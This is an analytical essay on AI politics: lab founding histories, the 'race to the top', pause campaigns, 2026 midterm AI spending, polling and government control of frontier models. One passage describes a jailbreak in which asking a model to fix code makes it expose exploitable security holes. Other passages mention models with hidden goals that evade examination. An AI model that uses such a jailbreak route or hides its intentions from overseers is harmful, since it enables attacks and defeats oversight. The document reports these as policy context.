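Warnings about AI may also have affected how fast it advanced. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers give it more computation and data. Partly because of these results, the same team led the training of GPT-3, which used about 250 times the compute of GPT-2. Anthropic says in a footnote that the team also wanted AI that could read and write because such systems would be easier to use in experiments on human values, so a project that greatly advanced the frontier was partly safety research.

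The founders left because they thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. Like Belrose, they believed that safety researchers need frontier models, partly because some safety methods work only on large ones. But a company has to pay for frontier models, so it needs investors and customers.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up "the deployment of dangerous technologies". It generally didn't publish its methods for making models more capable. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for research, and began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI set off the public boom in AI with ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was released.

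Anthropic probably did little to speed up AI development at first, because its founders would presumably have gone on building large models at OpenAI. That claim is much harder to defend in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic, which warns about the race, is now winning it and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. If Anthropic disappeared today, OpenAI would lose its closest competitor and have less reason to hurry.

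### The race to the top

Amodei answers with his "race to the top" theory, that a careful company pulls its rivals towards better practices. He stresses that this doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Besides the pressure through recruits, he expects rivals to copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better once it has detailed analyses of the risks.

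If this works, it strengthens the case for joining the race. In the made-up example, if the newcomer's practices spread and cut the leader's risk from 20 to 16 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 14 percent. The extra haste would then have to raise each lab's risk by 43 percent to cancel the gain.

There is some evidence that AI companies copy their rivals' practices. Outlook India reports that after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too. thezvi calls both commitments excellent but adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

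*Don't rely on a race to the top* objects more broadly that competition pushes companies to be safer but doesn't ensure that every one of them is safe enough, which it calls the adoption problem. It gives the example of untrustworthy models, which companies fix quickly because customers find them annoying. Customers can't notice a hidden goal that causes no trouble until the model is far more capable, so competition does much less to remove it.

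Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. thezvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, which is a bad trade-off if the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. A company that took this argument seriously would stay slightly behind and accept less influence. Anthropic did roughly that in 2022, but has since chosen to lead. Nobody has tried to measure whether the safety practices it spread are worth speeding up the field.

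### Musk's signature

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI the same year. He set it up as a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, although he told the jury in 2026 that the people building AGI should not have to generate financial returns. When Savitt confronted him with the letter, he called it "just an open, non-binding letter", as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* records.

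Many people suspect he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. The letter would have allowed that, but nobody paused, so he gained no time from it.

The campaign for a pause is also unlikely to have given Musk the idea of starting a lab. Robertson (2026) describes an earlier email in which he wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to build one through Tesla. xAI was thus at least his third attempt at the same plan. He had money, and investors were eager to buy into AI after ChatGPT, so he would very probably have started it without the letter. His signature did more damage to the campaign, because it gave opponents a famous example of someone who asked others to stop and then entered the race.

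### Which half of the message people hear

Advocates of a pause argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that people should therefore stop building it. Most of these founders accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Altman considered stopping AI and gave up on the idea in the same email. Hassabis objected to a moratorium, arguing that chips would keep improving and leave the world at the mercy of "random actors" afterwards. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense, and he still opposes one. Anthropic's 2023 plan allowed for a halt, but only if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible.

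Hardly anyone was asking DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to stop when they began. In 2010 Yudkowsky's institute wanted to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and a listener who took that seriously could reasonably have started a careful lab. The companies' histories are therefore evidence against warning people about AI without asking for restraint, but much weaker evidence against campaigns that mainly ask that nobody build superintelligence.

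Critics reply that advocates can't choose which part of their message people hear. Arguing for a pause requires explaining why AI is so dangerous, and an ambitious listener may remember only that it is powerful and that somebody will build it first. Musk endorsed both the warning and the call to slow down, but still built AI. Governments may also hear the message and want the technology for themselves.

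The reply is right about the risk, but warnings are now less likely to inspire new companies. In 2010, most people who heard a warning about superintelligence had never seriously considered the idea. By 2026, AI companies were telling investors how powerful their products would become, and a newcomer needed enormous sums to compete. For example, xAI raised $20 billion in a single round. Few people who hear a warning today could found a frontier lab, and those who could have surely heard of AI already. Warnings can still draw talented people into existing labs, though they also drive some out, such as Jacob Coxon.

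The founding stories also leave out everyone who heard the same warnings and decided not to build AI. Some of them became safety researchers or campaigners, and some may have avoided AI altogether. Nobody has counted them, so we can't say whether the warnings produced more builders than they discouraged. Mallaby thinks AI's developers, like most people, are both excited and frightened by technology, and go ahead despite the fear. On that view, some of them would have built AI even without the warnings, and safety gave them a respectable reason for doing so.

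Altman decided to start an AI lab in 2015 because he believed nobody could stop AI. A call for restraint at least challenges that belief, which a warning alone does not. While a pause looks hopeless, a worried engineer can still reason as Altman did. If a coordinated pause looked achievable, that engineer would lose the best excuse for starting another careful lab.

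## Do calls for a pause provoke a political backlash?

A worried engineer will believe in a coordinated pause only if governments look likely to agree on one. Critics say that campaigners make this less likely by provoking a backlash, which could happen in four ways:

- Opponents organise and spend money to defeat politicians who favour regulation.
- One party takes up the cause, and the other turns against it.
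- The catastrophe doesn't come, and the people who warned of it lose their credibility.
- Radicals make moderate proposals look extreme, or a few of their followers turn violent.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections.

### What the industry spent its money on

American super PACs may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backing from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year (Pigman 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). It was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, much of it against candidates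 sceptical of crypto.

Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, then founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the results when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

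| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future lost most of its riskier bets, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The network and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which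 Trump had won by 18 points.

The timing suggests that calls for a pause did not provoke this spending. Leading the Future began two months before the October 2025 letter against superintelligence and seven months before the data-centre moratorium bill. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* reports that its goal was a Congress that would replace state AI laws with a single set of federal rules. The two sides were still divided over whether to do this after the election, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

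The choice of Bores as the first target also suggests that milder regulation is enough to provoke a backlash. He had written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI companies without requiring a pause. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes how the attack at first helped his campaign for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. A campaigner who gave up on a pause and worked for Bores's law instead would have faced the same opponents with the same funding.

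The network spent little when calls to slow down were loudest, in September and October 2026. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and it reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Some donors may still give partly because they fear a pause. Lonsdale defended the network in November 2025 by warning about "crazy populists", a term that could cover almost anyone who wants to restrain the industry.

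The advertisements seldom tried to turn voters against regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) noted that an earlier advertisement for the Texan mentioned "American technology investment" but not AI directly. The attacks on Bores focused on his past job at Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded.

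The network also lost support because it defeated Bores. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, cut his ties with it. Some of the politicians it helped then took positions it opposed. For example, it spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

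Money may work better in Congress than with voters, since blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending.

### What voters want

After the election Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He didn't name the poll. The closest match is a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent chose "too quickly", 2 percent "too slowly" and 19 percent "at about the right pace", while 16 percent weren't sure. In the same survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so Wiblin may have mixed up two figures.

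In a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64 percent of respondents said AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 percent said the pace is about right, and 8 percent said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

People answer polls about slowing AI differently when the question mentions stopping it or competing with China. A CBS and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026 found that Americans want AI to slow down, but very few want to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Slowing down conflicts with that goal unless China slows down too.

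In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup had found that the same share of adults favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. These polls are good evidence of public support for slowing AI development, but much weaker evidence of support for halting it.

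Opinion looked similar three years earlier. YouGov polled 1,001 people in July 2023, and 72 percent preferred to slow AI development while 8 percent preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favours caution commissioned that poll, and its question differed from the later ones, so the results can't be read as a trend.

The share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. The first pause letter appeared only in March 2023, so it can't explain much of that early rise. Pew's polls show no sign that calls for a pause have turned Americans against caution, and little sign that they made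 Americans want it.

### The votes in Congress

Polarisation would do more damage than the industry's money, because no strong law can pass with one party's votes alone. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill that every Democrat supports still needs four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI rules and would probably veto such a bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

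In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But CBS found that views on AI don't closely follow partisanship, and Wiblin reports that almost 80 percent of Republicans would keep safety rules even if that slowed development. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also helped lead the push to act on AI.

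The midterms could change that. Democrats won far more seats than expected, many of them after attacking technology companies and data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes a Republican lobbyist who thinks the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. Republicans may decide to change their position, or they may come to see AI regulation as a weapon their opponents used against them.

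AI was only one cause of the midterm result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause. Any lasting partisan feeling also has more to do with data centres and jobs than with a pause, which few candidates proposed.

Congress has not passed any of the bills to slow or halt frontier AI, but attempts to override state AI laws have also stalled. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add an override to the Republican budget package, but it was dropped after resistance from both parties. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states whose AI rules it considers excessive, though a future president could cancel that order. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state laws, and a nonprofit linked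 to Leading the Future urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

### Leicht's second-best pause

The alliance that defended state laws included people worried about children, jobs, electricity bills and extinction. Some advocates of a pause hope it can also pass a law of its own. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the politics of AI, argues that the attempt would go badly. His March 2026 essay, *Press Play To Continue*, is addressed to people who care mainly about catastrophic risk.

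He begins by arguing that AI development is going better than anyone had a right to expect, because limited computing power holds back sudden leaps, several private companies share the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this arrangement, work might later resume under worse conditions.

A pause also appeals to politicians who are poorly placed to pass it. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left, had introduced the data-centre moratorium the week before, and Hawley, on the populist right, sympathised with their concerns. Ideas that unite these two wings, such as a cap on credit card interest, seldom become law, because moderates can block them. Leicht expects moderates to condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals aren't hostile to technology.

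If some shock let the alliance win anyway, its members would have to bargain over details, and nearly all the other causes have larger lobbies than catastrophic risk. Leicht thinks negotiators might drop a ban on chip exports, or limits on what companies do with unreleased models. The sponsors would also want a victory before the presidential primaries. They could pass a domestic moratorium by then but not negotiate a treaty, so they would pass the moratorium and promise the treaty for later.

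Leicht considers this second-best pause worse than no pause, because chips, money and talent would move to other countries. Instead he wants transparency rules, then a supervised market for independent audits, and then narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects nearly every step of Leicht's argument. The writer argues that a pause gives people time to improve the situation, rather than replacing it with a random new one. The writer adds that concern about AI is rising so fast that moderates' current caution is a poor guide to what they will support later. The writer also expects the national security establishment to resist a unilateral pause, and the president to veto it or seek an international one instead.

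The critic's best point is that Leicht's story requires campaigners who are strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms, which the critic finds unlikely. The critic also argues that a movement against AI is forming in any case, so people who fear extinction should join it and steer it.

Leicht replied that this combination is quite plausible. A small group can help popularise a simple demand, but would need much more power to make a large alliance accept a burdensome and complicated one, such as waiting for a treaty. He also found the prediction about national security officials too convenient, because the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to block it. He mainly fears for the reputation of people who worry about extinction, since he expects the wider movement to exist with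 or without them.

In a final reply, the critic argued that "pause AI" is too obvious an idea to suppress, and that campaigners can't do much damage if they have little influence. If a pause is enacted, the critic said, it will probably be because people have understood the danger, and they will then want an international pause.

So the two disagree about whether advocates can make a pause popular and still shape its terms. The more harmful a flawed pause would be, the more control advocates need. The invented values used earlier were +10 for a well-made pause and −2 for a flawed one. With those values, a campaign that makes a pause more likely does more good than harm if a pause it causes has more than a one-in-six chance of being well made. If a flawed pause is worth −10, that chance must be more than one in two.

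The drafts so far suggest that Leicht was too pessimistic about export controls. The moratorium bill would already ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, and Wiblin thinks both parties probably have majorities for stronger controls on exports to China. Leicht knew of the export clause and objected that it does nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that move. The September bill from Sanders and Casar still centres on the fear of superintelligence rather than on jobs or the environment.

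His argument holds up well on the treaty, though, because that bill doesn't make the American pause wait for one. These are also the sponsors' own drafts, and nobody has yet had to compromise on them to win votes.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Some advocates accept that a pause won't pass soon but defend the demand because they hope it will make milder rules look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect.

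Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. They described the same moderate group to everyone and varied the other group. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone didn't have this effect. This is a problem for the argument that calls for an AI pause help more moderate groups, because a pause is a radical demand that most of its supporters pursue by lawful means.

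A study of real protests is consistent with the experiments. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the protest.

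Both studies measured the public's sympathy for moderate groups, not how senators vote. Leicht adds that a flank can help only if there are moderates who share its broad goal, and in March he saw none. Moderate Democrats had attacked the moratorium within hours of its introduction, using words like "idiocy" and "China First". He also feared that any moderate who did borrow from the campaign would take the popular worry about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

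That description was fair in March, but by September Amodei and Altman were asking for a slower pace while rejecting a pause, which is exactly the position a radical flank is supposed to help. Leicht himself moved close to it. The summary of his interview with Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast says that a pause wouldn't work "but a coordinated slowdown might". Campaigners can't claim much credit for this, since the summer's hacking incidents explain it at least as well. Still, the demand for a pause evidently didn't prevent a moderate wing from forming.

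### Violence

After an attack that critics linked to the movement, one critic wrote that the rhetoric of the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI had always had the potential to cause violence and that the danger now seemed "no longer hypothetical". Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reprints the exchange that followed. Yudkowsky objected that what everyone else may say about important matters can't depend on fear of what a madman might do. The writer Sarah Haider thought people who expect catastrophe have only two bad options: play down the risk, or state it honestly and accept that someone may act on it violently. She didn't hold them guilty of the attack but said they couldn't pretend to have had nothing to do with it.

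Haider's description is hard to dispute. Anyone who says that a few companies may kill everybody gives an unstable listener a motive for violence, whether or not the statement is true. Campaigners can lower the risk by condemning violence and directing anger at laws instead of individuals, but they can't remove it without giving up the warning. Calling for an audit instead of a pause wouldn't help much if the warning stayed the same.

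Opponents of a pause gain most from an attack if the public can't tell one group from another. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics made moderates look better by contrast, but participants read about two clearly separate groups. A critic who blames a whole "fringe of the AI safety world" encourages the public to treat the groups as one. The experiments don't justify violence, because they measured attitudes in a survey, and one killing could lead to arrests, surveillance of campaigners and a loss of allies, which no survey would measure.

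### Warnings that don't come true

Bostrom feared that people would ignore the warnings, see no catastrophe, and stop listening. That hasn't happened so far. In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, and the share of Americans worried about AI hasn't fallen since the first letter.

The years since the 2023 letter don't yet show whether failed predictions provoke a backlash. Few of the people who signed it predicted a disaster within three years, and the incidents of 2026 made them look more credible than they would after a quiet decade. A campaign that names a date takes a greater risk. If it says that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and the year passes normally, opponents will quote the prediction against everyone who favours regulation, including people who never made it. A successful pause would create a similar problem, because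 no disaster would happen and nobody could prove that the pause had prevented one.

Others complain that talk of extinction discredits or crowds out concern about harms AI already causes, such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout. The experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so they don't show whether legislators with little time neglect one problem for the other.

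### Disasters and campaigns

If events change minds more than campaigns do, both the hopes and the fears about calls for a pause may be exaggerated. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea to an absurd conclusion. E/acc, short for effective accelerationism, is the movement for building AI as fast as possible. The essay claims that accidents like Chernobyl, not activists, held back nuclear power. It concludes that accelerationists should accept safety rules now, to avoid a disaster that would lead to decades of restriction, and that advocates of a pause should want fast, careless development, because it would soon produce one.

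The essay ends with an admission that it is a joke, but some people take its premise seriously. Wiblin believes that the breach at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The breach was an accident, but Coxon's resignation, which included a call for a pause, was also campaigning.

The public's views seem to have changed less than Congress's. Almost the same share of people thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's February survey, five months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, as in the Associated Press poll in the autumn. The questions differ slightly, but a large shift would probably still have shown up. The incidents may have mattered mainly by giving politicians and executives a reason to act on a worry voters already had.

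The essay's own premises undermine its plan as advice to campaigners. It concedes that the worst dangers of superintelligence may give no clear sign until it is too late, so the medium-sized disaster that would help campaigners might never come, or might turn out to be larger. One commenter noted that the famous nuclear accidents all involved peaceful uses. They are therefore weak evidence about whether an accident would slow an arms race, which is the harder problem with AI. People who had welcomed a disaster would also deserve to lose the public's trust.

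A disaster doesn't determine the content of the law that follows it, either. Wiblin expects that a more serious incident could, within days, make politicians 10 or 100 times as willing to act. Legislators who know little about AI would then take over from the specialists, and the public might want to see the companies punished. He guesses that the slogan would be "ban superintelligence". Leicht expects a second-best pause under similar conditions. He concludes that safety advocates should avoid calling for a pause, while Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation now, before the political mood changes.

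## Would governments answer with secrecy, military control or a permanent ban?

Leicht and Wiblin both worry about what Congress might pass in a panic, but a president can act much faster. In June 2026 the White House took two of Anthropic's newest models offline without needing a new law.

People who call for a pause want governments to pay attention to AI. Critics fear that governments could respond by racing harder and moving the work into secret military projects, by adopting whatever crude measure is at hand, or by setting up controls that outlive their purpose.

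### AI as a strategic asset

Some founders of AI labs heard the warnings about superintelligence and decided to build it themselves. A defence official might likewise conclude that their country must build it first. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) complains that people who fear AI are now persuading Western governments, too, that superintelligence can be built and would be supremely powerful.

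Securitisation, in which a government comes to treat a subject mainly as a matter of national security, could close off some ways of slowing AI. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a slowdown that begins with public outrage at AI's harms, after which regulation gets heavier and supporting AI companies becomes politically damaging. Such a slowdown works only if securitisation stays fairly weak and governments don't come to see AI as a race for survival.

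A pause that exempted national security could make matters worse, because companies would stop training stronger models but a defence ministry could continue. Bostrom thinks such an exemption might lead to more work on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and perhaps less competent alignment work. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, but it could hardly do that for a classified programme.

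Even a milder rule could widen the gap in access between insiders and the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes that labs keep developing more capable models but release them only after thorough testing, as drug companies do with new drugs. The companies, and any agencies with early access, would then have the strongest models for longer before the public could use them.

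Campaigners can ask for a pause that also covers military projects. Governments would find that harder to accept, and inspectors would find it harder to verify because states hide military work more carefully than companies hide products.

### What governments have done so far

In March 2025, Leicht wrote in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that AI's shift into national security was not a foregone conclusion. By August 2026, in *Locked Down*, he considered it inevitable. Two interventions in 2026 help explain the change.

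In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, officials were apparently worried that the model might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve both more customers and the government. No law gave the White House this power. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have damaged an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

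In June the administration used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which it had learned about from Amazon. According to Zvi, in *AI #173*, the jailbreak was to ask Fable to fix a piece of code. The model would find the security holes to repair them, and a hacker could then exploit them. Older models found the same holes easily. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix this before Fable came back. Zvi considered that impossible, because any model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. The models were still offline a week later. Leicht writes that the administration accepted Fable's release only after agonising negotiations, in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that make Fable refuse dangerous requests.

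Transformer and Leicht describe several other moves in 2026:

- Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same terms.
- The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the White House also worked on guidance that would let agencies use Mythos.
- Officials considered restrictions on open-weight models, and control of AI policy moved from technology entrepreneurs towards the intelligence agencies.
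- Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first state moratorium on data centres.
- China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company.

None of these moves amounts to a takeover of a frontier company, and there is no sign that calls for a pause caused the two interventions. Neither Transformer nor Zvi lists such calls as a cause, and Leicht attributes the wider shift to security risks and the year's hacking incidents. The employees' letter of July and Amodei's September essay came too late to have contributed. The October 2025 letter and Sanders's data-centre bill came earlier, so timing doesn't rule them out. Officials made these decisions in private and the accounts are by outsiders, so some influence may have gone unreported.

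Rivalry with China appears more often as a reason to avoid restrictions. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, it argued that the law "jeopardizes the United States' position as the global AI leader". Bessent told the Wall Street Journal both that somebody might use AI to create something "10 times worse than Covid" and that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over".

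The administration did not take over the labs in response to the September calls for a slowdown. Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Beijing's reply was hostile and, according to Alberto, included the phrase "Cold War playbook". This gives some support to the fear that calls for restraint sharpen international rivalry, but nobody has shown that either government sped up its AI work as a result.

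Within about three months, the same administration shut down two models because it considered them too dangerous and also rejected a slowdown. A government can take more control of AI without slowing its progress.

### How a lockdown could grow

Leicht expects interventions like these to accumulate. Officials will keep asking AI companies, reasonably, whether someone could download a model and train away its safeguards, whether a customer could jailbreak a widely available one, and whether a foreign agency could steal one from an ordinary data centre. The companies can honestly answer only that such misuse is unlikely or would take time. Intelligence officials won't accept that risk, so they will tighten access a little each time. The companies will go along, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them.

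Leicht thinks a lockdown could last. The US government failed to contain encryption software, which was easy to spread, but frontier AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A government that controls the best AI can also use it to monitor chips, watch for competing projects and extend its own lead.

He accepts that security controls are coming and wants to divide the power over them. Civilian agencies would share it with the intelligence services, Congress would share it with the president, and outside bodies would share it with the government. The drift that Leicht describes can happen without a pause, but dividing power would matter under a pause too, because an agency that enforced one alone would gain many of the same powers.

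### What frightened politicians would reach for

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published in November 2026, Leicht predicts that the speed of AI progress will soon alarm politicians. He thinks both Congress and the president could be willing to restrain it, even if China doesn't agree to do the same. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, politicians may shut down a lab or two, ban the release of new models, or make companies use all their compute to serve customers. They might also summon the chief executives and tell them to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

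The June shutdown was already a step in that direction, and politicians still have few other options. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht says they don't know which specific policies to ask for but will enter 2027 feeling that they have to do something.

He wants people to prepare three forms of pacing and use them in sequence. Existing proposals fit them fairly well.

| Form | What the government restricts | Existing proposal | Main difficulty |
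|---|---|---|---|
| Input limits | The resources, mainly compute, that go into improving AI | The AI Futures Project's cap on research compute | Companies can game them |
| Safety gates | Further development until a model meets a safety standard | Amodei's proposed power to block models that lack matching safety improvements | Someone has to write a precise standard |
| Speed limits | How much progress developers may make at a time | Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody agrees on how to measure progress |

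Input limits are popular because compute is easy to measure and companies can readily agree on limits. For example, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might shift some compute from research to serving customers. But a company could disguise experiments as computing for customers.

Speed limits come closest to what many supporters of pacing want. Ball signed the July letter, and thezvi quotes him as saying that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Another supporter quoted there admits having no idea how to measure a speed limit. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each lab work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster. A lab could break the promise if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Since most labs consider themselves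 more careful than their rivals, this exception would need a strict standard of proof to keep labs from using it too easily.

Leicht also argues that pacing could suit people who want AI to advance quickly. Their worst outcome is a crackdown close to nationalisation, with officials deciding who may build and use AI. He thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians. Moderate limits could prevent it by giving cyberdefenders time to recover from one model before the next arrives, and lawmakers time to pass a bill within one generation of models. The subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarises the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

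If pacing would delay progress by a year and a crackdown would delay it by ten, an accelerationist should accept pacing that lowers the chance of a crackdown by more than 10 percentage points. But pacing might raise that chance, because an agency with the staff and legal powers to enforce a limit on the pace of development could enforce a ban with little extra effort.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has the same two worries. Its guest post on Noah Smith's blog, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues for preparing now, partly because a backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. But they aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, since a government might carry it out badly. If pacing became necessary, they would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe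 risks. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources into safer work or into spreading existing AI. They also oppose any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

### Why a pause might never end

In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite AI pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He thought governments could cause one by banning advanced AI outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or writing rules so strict that nobody can meet them.

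He expected a temporary pause to be extended by default, for two reasons. If the law requires companies to prove that a new system is safe, they may never manage it, because the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. Officials who expect a dangerous jump when the pause ends will also hesitate to end it, and the overhang that causes the jump grows with each year they wait.

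Bostrom also suggests a psychological mechanism by which officials might postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date came round. They would be like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but stands at the edge thinking "not yet", then thinks the same a minute later.

Delay could become endless even if nobody procrastinates. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy, with decades left to live. They can wait for a safer system, while the old and sick can't. By the time these officials grow old, younger ones with their own reasons to wait have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion could keep postponing.

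Repeated delay isn't always a mistake, though. Officials are right to postpone superintelligence at each review if it is still too dangerous. They go wrong only if they keep waiting when more delay would no longer make AI much safer.

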